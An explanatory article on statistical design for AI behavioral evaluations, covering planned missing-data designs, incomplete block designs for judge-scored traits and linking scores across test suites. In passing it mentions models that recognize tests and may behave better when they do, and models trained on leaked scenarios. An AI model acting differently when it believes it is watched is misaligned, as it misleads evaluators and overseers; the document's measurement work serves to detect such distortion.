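A recent mental health study used planned gaps in its data to learn about its questions before scoring anyone individually. *Calibration, Validation and Utility of ARTEMIS‐A* (Burn, Stochl and colleagues, 2026) describes the development of a web app that screens secondary school pupils in England for mental health difficulties. The app's item bank has 175 questions from ten existing questionnaires, too many for one pupil to answer, so the researchers divided them among six forms of 41 questions and randomly gave each pupil one form.

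The six forms make a ring, and each shares questions with the forms on either side. Five questions, the global anchors, appear in all six.

| Questions | Forms 1 and 6 | Forms 2 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| In all six forms | 5 | 5 |
| Shared with one neighbor | 8 | 8 |
| Shared with the other neighbor | 6 | 8 |
| In this form only | 22 | 20 |
| Total | 41 | 41 |

The bank therefore consists of 5 global anchors, 46 questions shared by neighboring forms and 124 that appear in only one form. (The paper's main text gives 28 single-form questions for the middle forms, but only the figure of 20 in its diagram's caption adds up.) Each pupil's form left out 77 percent of the bank.

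Burn and colleagues analyzed all six forms together with a graded response model, leaving the planned gaps empty. The model had one general factor, which they interpreted as psychological distress, and three others with no clear meaning. The app then used the results to choose questions adaptively. Among 103 pupils who also had a full diagnostic assessment, it needed a median of four questions. Its scores would correctly rank a pupil with a diagnosed condition relative to one without about 81 percent of the time.

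The design is connected but not balanced. Forms that are not neighbors share only the five anchors, and no pupil answers single-form questions from two different forms. The data therefore can't be used to check whether two such questions are related beyond what general distress explains. Random allocation also cannot correct for differences between pupils who finished and those who did not. The study recruited 3,183 pupils, but the calibration used only the 2,276 who answered every question on their form.

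AI evaluators could divide the work in the same way, using planned gaps on many inexpensive models to learn how provoking each scenario is, then testing the few most important models much more thoroughly.

### When the individuals are AI models

A ranking scores each AI model individually, like a single student, so the group averages that make booklets work in schools are not available. There are also far fewer models than students, so assigning scenarios at random can easily give one model milder scenarios than another.

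In a three-form design for the running example, every model runs S1 and two of the other three scenarios. The three forms can be assigned to the three models in six ways, and plain averages rank the models correctly in four of them. But if A runs S1, S3 and S4 while B runs S1, S2 and S3, A averages 5.33 and B only 5, so A wrongly looks more sycophantic. The gaps are MCAR in all six assignments. The additive model recovers the correct differences in all six because any two models share S1 and one other scenario.

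Running all three models on the same three scenarios would also give the right order, even with plain averages, but the evaluator would learn nothing about the fourth scenario. To see this tradeoff in a larger suite, suppose there are seven models and 70 scenarios, and that scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 2 points, apart from the model and scenario effects. In the rotated design below, three models run each scenario, and each pair of models shares ten scenarios.

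| Design | Runs per model | Standard error of the difference between two models | Chance of reversing a true gap of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every model runs all 70 | 70 | 0.34 | 0.2% |
| Every model runs the same 30 | 30 | 0.52 | 3% |
| Rotated sets of 30 | 30 | 0.59 | 4% |

For the rotated design, the squared standard error is

2kσ² / (λv) = 2 × 3 × 4 / (10 × 7) = 0.34

where k is the number of models per scenario, σ² is the random variance, λ is the number of scenarios each pair shares and v is the number of models. Rotation makes the comparison slightly less precise because the additive model has to estimate how provoking each scenario is from only three models.

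An evaluator who only needs a ranking should therefore draw one random set of scenarios and run every model on it. Rotating scenarios across models is better for learning about the scenarios themselves. If one of the 70 makes nearly every model lie, a rotated design will include it, while a single random set of 30 has a 57 percent chance of missing it. A compromise is to run some scenarios on every model and rotate the rest.

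Unlike students, AI models don't tire, and testing them has no equivalent of a 90-minute limit. If each scenario starts a new conversation, its position in the suite also makes no difference. An evaluator who had planned ten runs of each scenario could keep all the scenarios and run each one fewer times. Since repeated runs often resemble each other, this may reduce precision only slightly.

### Seven traits in seven scenarios

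The gaps considered so far come from not running a model on a scenario. An evaluator can also run every model on every scenario but score only some of the traits. Gonzalez and Rutkowski describe a balanced design with seven blocks in seven forms, which can be adapted for this purpose by putting traits in place of blocks and scenarios in place of forms:

| Scenario | Traits scored |
|---|---|
| 1 | Sycophancy, deception, power-seeking |
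| 2 | Deception, over-refusal, unprompted initiative |
| 3 | Over-refusal, power-seeking, blackmail |
| 4 | Power-seeking, unprompted initiative, harmful compliance |
| 5 | Unprompted initiative, blackmail, sycophancy |
| 6 | Blackmail, harmful compliance, deception |
| 7 | Harmful compliance, sycophancy, over-refusal |

The judge gives 21 scores per model instead of 49. It scores each trait in 7 × 3 / 7 = 3 scenarios. Across those three scenarios, the trait appears once with each of the other six traits, so each of the 21 possible pairs appears together in exactly one scenario.

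If the evaluator uses this table for every model, all the models have the same gaps. Their sycophancy averages all come from scenarios 1, 5 and 7, so the models can be compared without adjustment. Comparing different traits of one model is less safe, because its deception average comes from scenarios 1, 2 and 6, which may be more provoking.

One shared scenario per pair of traits is also too little to show much about how traits are related. A correlation between sycophancy and deception across models would depend entirely on scenario 1. With 70 scenarios, the evaluator can repeat the pattern ten times, randomly assigning scenarios to rows. Each trait then has 30 scores per model, and each pair of traits shares ten scenarios.

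Perfect balance is possible only for certain numbers of traits and scenarios. With eight traits and three per scenario, the smallest balanced design needs 56 scenarios. A near-balanced design is usually good enough. *Near-Balanced Incomplete Block Designs with An Application to Poster Competitions* (2018) simulated judges who each reviewed only some of the posters. Giving every poster about the same number of reviews improved the results over random assignment. Additionally balancing how often each pair of posters shared a judge made no significant difference.

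A model can't show every trait in every scenario, so the lottery should include only trait-scenario pairs where the trait could appear.

### Costs and the judge

Leaving out traits usually saves much less than leaving out scenarios. If a run costs $1 and judging one trait costs 5 cents, running seven scenarios and scoring all seven traits costs $9.45 per model. The design above produces 21 scores but still needs seven runs, so it costs $8.05, a saving of 15 percent. Running three scenarios and scoring all seven traits also produces 21 scores but costs $4.05, a saving of 57 percent. However, an evaluator who keeps the transcripts can score omitted traits later, while an omitted scenario needs a new run, and the model may no longer be available.

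Judging may also become so cheap that there is little reason to skip traits. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested two decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. Ordinary AI judges cost 16 to 357 times as much but were significantly more accurate than either decision model in at most 6 of 27 comparisons. The tests used material such as essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies, so they do not show how well decision models would judge long transcripts of agents at work.

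The number of traits in a request can affect the scores. People who rate several qualities at once tend to let their impression of one influence their ratings of the others, which psychologists call the halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured this effect in AI judges and human raters who had scored the same traits in two sets of student essays. The AI judges' median halo, expressed as a correlation, was 0.19 on one set and 0.37 on the other, while the human raters' ranged from 0.36 to 0.59. Individual AI judges ranged from 0.07 to 0.58.

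Ahlqvist and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 scored more like a human when it judged a single dimension, which also suggests that shorter lists can change scores. Rao and Callison-Burch note that judging each criterion in a separate request multiplies the number of requests but raises the cost far less. Their conclusions about decision models were the same whether the AI judges scored criteria separately or together, although the accuracy figures changed.

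An evaluator should keep the number of traits the judge scores per request the same throughout a round. If the judge scored three traits at a time for one model and seven for another, a difference between the models' scores could come from the judge. Scoring each trait in a separate request avoids the problem.

### A procedure for one round

1. **Fix the target quantity.** Decide which set of scenarios the averages should describe, how much weight each scenario gets, and how small a difference between models matters.

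2. **Choose the common scenarios.** Every model should run the scenarios whose individual results matter most, plus a mix of mild and provoking ones for each trait. If the ranking is all that matters, make every scenario common and draw the set at random from the full suite.

3. **Randomize the rest.** Group the remaining scenarios by type and by how provoking they seem, and spread each group evenly over the forms. Then draw lots for which model gets which form, and save the list. *Design-based Causal Inference for Incomplete Block Designs* (2024) describes the same order of steps for experiments, with the possible subsets fixed first and the random assignment second.

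Scenarios can have different chances of selection, provided the evaluator knows them. A scenario with a one in four chance can count four times as much, when drawn, as one that is certain to be selected. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) used earlier models' results to choose the most informative questions for new ones. On MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, 1,500 questions chosen this way gave as narrow a confidence interval as about 7,500 drawn with equal chances. But the method used complete results from about 2,200 earlier models, far more than a new behavioral suite is likely to have.

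4. **Check connectedness.** Do this separately for each trait, since a table can be connected for sycophancy but not for deception. Then remove each model and each scenario in turn and check again, because a crash or a string of refusals could break a link that the plan relied on.

5. **Simulate the analysis.** Invent a complete table with plausible differences between models, random variation and some reactions specific to particular models. Delete the planned cells, run the intended analysis and compare the result with the complete table. Repeat this many times, including versions in which some models refuse the most provoking scenarios.

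Gonzalez and Rutkowski recommend simulating with realistic questions and abilities, because their own artificial data were cleaner than real data would be. When there are many possible designs, formulas can narrow the choice first. Brandmaier, Ghisletta and von Oertzen (2020), in *Optimal planned missing data design for linear latent growth curve models*, used formulas this way for studies that follow people over time, and suggest simulating only a short list of designs.

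A trial run also tests the software. The package mirt failed on some of the tables that Qu and colleagues simulated, even when relatively few scores were missing. An evaluator who discovers such a failure before testing begins can still change the design or the package.

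## Linking scores from different test suites

An evaluator who plans a round of testing can build in overlap, but many published scores come from suites that different organizations built separately, or that one organization rewrote between releases. Suppose a second evaluator reports a mean sycophancy score of 5.5 for a new model, W. This number lies between the true means of A and B in the running example, which are 5 and 6, but W may not be between them in sycophancy, because the second suite may provoke more or less of it than S1 to S4 do. Linking tries to put the two sets of scores on a comparable scale.

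### Four kinds of link

Educational researchers needed a vocabulary for this because schools, states and countries use different tests. Mislevy (1992), in *Linking Educational Assessments*, and Linn (1993), in *Linking Results of Distinct Assessments*, sorted links into much the same kinds, although Linn called projection "prediction". From strongest to weakest, they are:

| Kind | What the suites must share | What a reader may claim |
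|---|---|---|
| Equating | The same trait, specification and precision | The scores are interchangeable |
| Calibration | The same trait, but not the same difficulty or precision | Trait levels are comparable, allowing for unequal precision |
| Projection | Only a correlation between what they measure | One score predicts the other, with a stated error |
| Moderation | No common trait | Two scores have the same standing among tested models, or a panel judges them equivalent |

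Kolen and Brennan's textbook *Test Equating, Scaling, and Linking* reserves the word "equating" for forms built to the same specifications. An AI evaluator could meet that standard by writing 200 scenarios from one brief and splitting them at random into two suites.

Calibration can link a long suite and a short one that measure the same trait. Their estimates share a scale, but the short suite's estimates are noisier, which matters for any cutoff. Suppose trait levels follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a regulator flags every model that scores above 2. The regulator would flag 2.8 percent of models using a suite whose noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, and 7.9 percent using a suite whose noise has a standard deviation of 1.

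Projecting scores between two suites requires a separate formula for each direction. If the suites correlate at 0.6, a model 2 standard deviations above average on the first is predicted to be 1.2 above average on the second. Projecting 1.2 back to the first suite gives 0.72, not 2. The correlation may not hold for a new kind of model.

Moderation can match percentiles, so that the most sycophantic tenth of models on one suite counts as equal to the most sycophantic tenth on the other. If one evaluator tested mainly careful models, the models in those two groups behave quite differently.

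### Three designs

The most direct design runs the same models on both suites. Differences in the averages then come from the suites, apart from noise, and the evaluator can match means and standard deviations:

converted score = mean(old) + [SD(old) / SD(new)] × (new score − mean(new))

Bamer, McMullen and colleagues (2021), in *Linking scores on the 4- and 5-item versions*, studied a simple case. The Satisfaction With Life Scale has five statements, each rated from 1 to 7. Some people with serious injuries find the fifth, "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing", offensive, but a clinic that drops it can no longer compare its totals with older ones. The researchers used ratings from 17,897 people with brain, spinal cord or burn injuries who had answered all five, and prorated a total for each person from the first four.

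The prorated totals had a correlation of 0.97 with the real ones, partly because both include the same four answers. They were 0.39 points too high on average because the fifth statement gets lower ratings. They were also too high for satisfied people and too low for dissatisfied ones. The formula above would correct much of this error. With the published means and standard deviations (20.1 and 8.2 for real totals, 20.5 and 8.6 for prorated ones), it converts a prorated 30 to 29.2.

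No conversion removes the scatter, though. For 95 percent of people, the real total lay between 4.3 points below the prorated total and 3.5 points above it, and only 71 percent stayed in the same one of six satisfaction categories. These two totals came from the same people and shared their wording and four fifths of their content, while AI test suites usually have much less in common. Bamer and colleagues advise comparing four-item totals directly whenever the individual answers are available, and the same advice applies when evaluators publish scores for each scenario.

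AI models suit this design because they can take a second suite without tiring. The main obstacle is access, since developers retire old models and outside evaluators may never have been able to use them. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep, make good permanent reference points.

A second design gives each suite to a separate group and relies on random assignment to make the groups equivalent. This works with thousands of students, but a few models are too few. If models' trait levels have a standard deviation of 2 points and each suite gets six models, random assignment alone gives the difference between the group averages a standard error of 1.15 points. With 1,000 students per group, it would be 0.09. Evaluators also don't usually assign models at random. They test the models that have just come out, so a newer suite gets newer models, and any real change in behavior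 looks like a difference between suites.

In the anchor design, different groups of models take different suites that share some scenarios, called anchors. The evaluator uses the anchor scores to estimate how far the groups differ, then adjusts the other scores for that difference. Kolen and Brennan suggest that anchors make up at least 20 percent of a test with 40 or more items, and that they resemble the whole test in content and difficulty. Scenarios in which every new model gets the lowest score provide too little information to serve as anchors.

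### Mean-sigma linking and joint calibration

Suppose two evaluators have each fitted a 2PL model to their own suite. Each fit has its own zero and unit. Mean-sigma linking converts the new scale to the old one in four steps:

1. List the difficulty, b, of every anchor on both scales.
2. Divide the standard deviation of the old values by that of the new ones. Call the result k.
3. Subtract k times the new mean from the old mean. Call the result m.
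4. Replace each new θ with kθ + m, each new b with kb + m, and each new a with a/k.

If three anchors have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 on the new scale and −0.5, 1 and 2.5 on the old one, k is 1.5 and m is 1. A new model with θ = 0.8 on the new scale has θ = 2.2 on the old one. The predictions stay the same, as with any change of zero and unit.

The method is easy to check by hand, but k depends heavily on extreme anchors. If the third old difficulty were 3.7 instead of 2.5, k would rise to 2.13 and m to 1.4. The model at 0.8 would then get a linked score of 3.1, which is 0.9 too high, while a model at −0.8 would get a score only 0.1 too low.

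Joint calibration, also called concurrent calibration, skips the conversion:

1. Combine the two tables into one, with a row for every model and a column for every scenario. Each anchor gets a single column.
2. Leave the cells empty where a model did not take a scenario.
3. Fix the zero and the unit once for the whole table.
4. Estimate all the models and scenarios together.

A joint fit uses more of the data and gives well-measured anchors more weight. If the fit assumes a bell curve of trait levels, each group of models needs its own average, or shrinkage will pull the groups together. But a joint fit gives each anchor a single column, which forces the anchor to have the same difficulty in both suites. With separate fits, the evaluator can see a disagreement by comparing the anchor's two difficulty values, while in a joint fit it shows up only in the errors. A third option, fixed-parameter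 calibration, freezes the anchors at their old values, which keeps published scores unchanged but also preserves any old mistakes.

### Anchor drift

Anchor drift is a change in how an anchor behaves between suites. Say the second evaluator's suite includes S1, S2 and S3. With A's effect fixed at 0, the additive model gives those scenarios levels of 2, 4 and 6. The second evaluator fixes W's effect at 0 instead and gets the following:

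| Anchor | Level with A at 0 | Level with W at 0 | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| S2 | 4 | 4.7 | 0.7 |
| S3 | 6 | 7.8 | 1.8 |

The average shift is 1.0, which puts W one point above A, at 6.0. But suppose the second evaluator upgraded the AI that plays the user, and the new version begs for praise in S3. Without S3, the average shift is 0.6 and W should be at 5.6. The one bad anchor raises every model in the second suite by 0.4 points. A model that scores 0.2 points above W would be placed at 6.2, above B's 6, when it should be at 5.8.

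To find such anchors, an evaluator can compare each shift with the median, which one outlier barely affects. Here the median is 0.7, and S3's shift is 1.1 above it. If the shifts have standard errors of about 0.2, that gap is too large to be explained by noise. The evaluator then reads the S3 transcripts to look for a cause, repeats the link without S3, and reports both results. The evaluator should set the rule for dropping anchors before anyone sees the linked scores, because an evaluator who keeps removing anchors can choose where W ends up.

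The check assumes that most anchors are sound. With only three, S1 and S2 could have drifted together while S3 did not change. If every anchor drifts by the same amount, they still agree, and the drift looks like a difference between models.

Leaked scenarios are especially bad anchors. A developer may train a model on a published scenario, deliberately or by accident, and the model then behaves well in that scenario regardless of how it behaves in others. If S3 had leaked into the newer models' training data and its shift were −3.0, the average shift would be −0.6 and W's score would be 4.4, below A's. Even newer models that had not been trained on S3 would get the same undeserved improvement. Anchors have to be reused, and each reuse risks leaking them, so an evaluator needs a private set of anchors and a schedule for retiring the oldest.

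Models that recognize a test cause a similar problem. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that the model showed elevated awareness of being evaluated, though less than some other recent models. If new models recognize familiar anchors more often than fresh scenarios, and behave better when they do, the anchors make the whole group look milder than it is.

### Translated questions as anchors

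In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) used translations to test how often seemingly identical items behave differently. They ran 102 models on 250 mathematics questions in 11 languages (the MGSM benchmark) and 103 models on 400 questions in seven languages (Global MMLU, a knowledge test). Because the same models answered every version, differences between groups of models could not explain the results.

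Difficulty carried over moderately well between languages. For the mathematics questions, agreement between the difficulty rankings in the 11 languages was 0.54, on a scale where 1 is perfect and unrelated rankings would average about 0.09. Agreement on discrimination was only about 0.19.

The researchers then took the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking was most stable across languages as anchors, linked each language's scale to English, and tested the remaining questions one by one:

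| Benchmark | Questions with a significant shift | Range across languages | Average size of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | 48.3% | 34–63% | 1.14 |
| Global MMLU | 31.8% | 21–69% | 1.50 |

The shifts are in units of θ. Across both benchmarks, they correspond to a change of about 22 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer, and about 38 points for the flagged questions. Swahili had the highest rate on Global MMLU and tied with Telugu on MGSM.

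Reusing old scenarios without checking them is therefore a considerable risk, at least when their wording has changed. Translation changes a suite more than most version updates do, and the study covered only capability questions and models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. Some of the measured shift is also estimation noise. On the other hand, Dhar and colleagues chose the anchors for their stability in the same data, which makes them look more stable than they are. They did not test individual questions for shifts in discrimination, because they could find no anchors stable enough for that test. This favors linking on difficulty alone when anchors are few.

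### A new judge on old scenarios

Changing the judge can break a suite's link to past scores even when every scenario stays the same. If a new judge scores every transcript one point higher for sycophancy, all the anchors shift by 1.0, so the drift check misses the change and every new model looks a point worse. This can be corrected by keeping the old transcripts and having the new judge score them too. Both judges then grade the same behavior, as in the design where the same models take both suites.

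Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, took five benchmarks that test whether models comply with harmful requests and separated each one's prompts from its scorer (the judge model, instructions and scale). They then tried all 25 combinations of prompt set and scorer on 13 open models. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers graded that answer.

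The prompts from ForbiddenQuestions show how much the scorer matters:

| Scorer | Share of answers rated unsafe |
|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | about 45% |
| HarmEval | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | about 12% |

The ForbiddenQuestions scorer counts almost any answer as unsafe, while the JailbreakBench scorer requires specific harmful details. Overall, changing the scorer moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did. The median standard deviation was 0.155 across scorers and 0.099 across prompts. The scorer had the larger effect for only 8 of the 13 models, and the researchers call the comparison suggestive.

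If scorers differed only in strictness, they would rank the models in the same order, and a conversion table could link their scores. The order stayed nearly the same at the extremes. Gemma-2 was among the three safest models in every combination, and two models deliberately modified to remove their refusals were always among the four least safe. (This comparison excludes the ForbiddenQuestions scorer, which barely separates models.) In the middle, the ranks of a model further trained for finance spanned nine of the 13 places, and those of two others spanned six, which no order-preserving conversion can correct.

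Benchmarks that use the same category name may measure different things. Khan and Hadfield-Menell measured how closely model rankings agreed across benchmarks for the same category, and across categories within the same benchmark. For fraud, the average correlation was 0.84 across benchmarks and 0.81 across categories, so a projection from one benchmark to another is reasonable. For privacy, it was 0.29 across benchmarks and 0.69 across categories. A model's privacy rank reflected the choice of benchmark more than it reflected privacy, so a link between two such scores is moderation at best. The researchers treat this analysis as exploratory.

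The testing environment can break a link as well. In one Anthropic test, a model tries to make a small language model train faster. The company found that the test had been running on whatever processor was available, so it fixed the processor and reran the older models for the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5:

| Model | Published speedup | Speedup on fixed processor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.09 | 30.75 |
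| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.77 | 50.67 |

Rerunning the models corrected the old scores. Adding a constant to them would not have worked, because Opus 4.7's lead grew from about 5 to about 20.

### Linking error

Linking error is the uncertainty that the link itself adds. If the anchors are a sample of those the evaluator might have used, a simple estimate is

linking error = standard deviation of the shifts / √(number of anchors)

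The standard error of the link is the standard deviation of the anchors' shifts divided by the square root of the number of anchors. For shifts of 0.5, 0.7 and 1.8, this is 0.70 / √3, or 0.40 points. Linking error does not affect comparisons within a suite, because it moves every model's score there by the same amount, but it adds to the other errors in comparisons between suites. If W and B each have a standard error of 0.2, linking error raises the standard error of the difference between them from 0.28 to 0.49. More runs of W cannot reduce the linking error, which shrinks only with more anchors or more consistent ones.

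For example, Anthropic adapted the Epoch Capabilities Index for internal use by adding its own unpublished benchmarks, as described in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. It used joint calibration on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models and benchmarks connect the public and internal data. Anthropic calls the link "sparse" and warns that its scores are not directly comparable with the public index.

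Having few benchmarks in common across companies matters little when Anthropic compares its own models, which share many internal benchmarks. It matters much more when comparing a Claude model with another company's model. If four benchmarks linked the two companies' scores and their shifts had a standard deviation of 4 index points, the linking error would be 2 points, however many internal benchmarks Anthropic had run on each Claude model.

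Anthropic also refits the whole index for each new system card, so old scores change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives lower values for two earlier models than the cards from June and July:

| System card | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 161.29 | – | – |
| July | 161.3 | 162.1 | – |
| September | 159.46 | 160.73 | 161.98 |

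Opus 5 scores slightly higher than Mythos 5.1 when each model's score is taken from its own launch card, but Mythos 5.1 leads by 1.25 points in the September fit. Neither lead is reliable, because the 95 percent intervals are about 9 to 11 points wide.

The two older models fell by similar amounts, 1.8 and 1.4 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is fixed at 130, about 30 points below them, so a 5 percent change in the unit would move each by about 1.5 points. New benchmark results could have caused such a change even though the models stayed the same.

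Anthropic notes that the shifts are well within its error bars, which it computes by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80 percent of the benchmarks. This captures some of the uncertainty in the link, because the connecting benchmarks drop in and out too. But the bars may be too narrow, because any two subsamples share most of their benchmarks. For a plain average, results from random 80 percent subsamples vary only half as much as the standard error. Two Claude models are best compared using scores from the latest card, where a single fit produced both.
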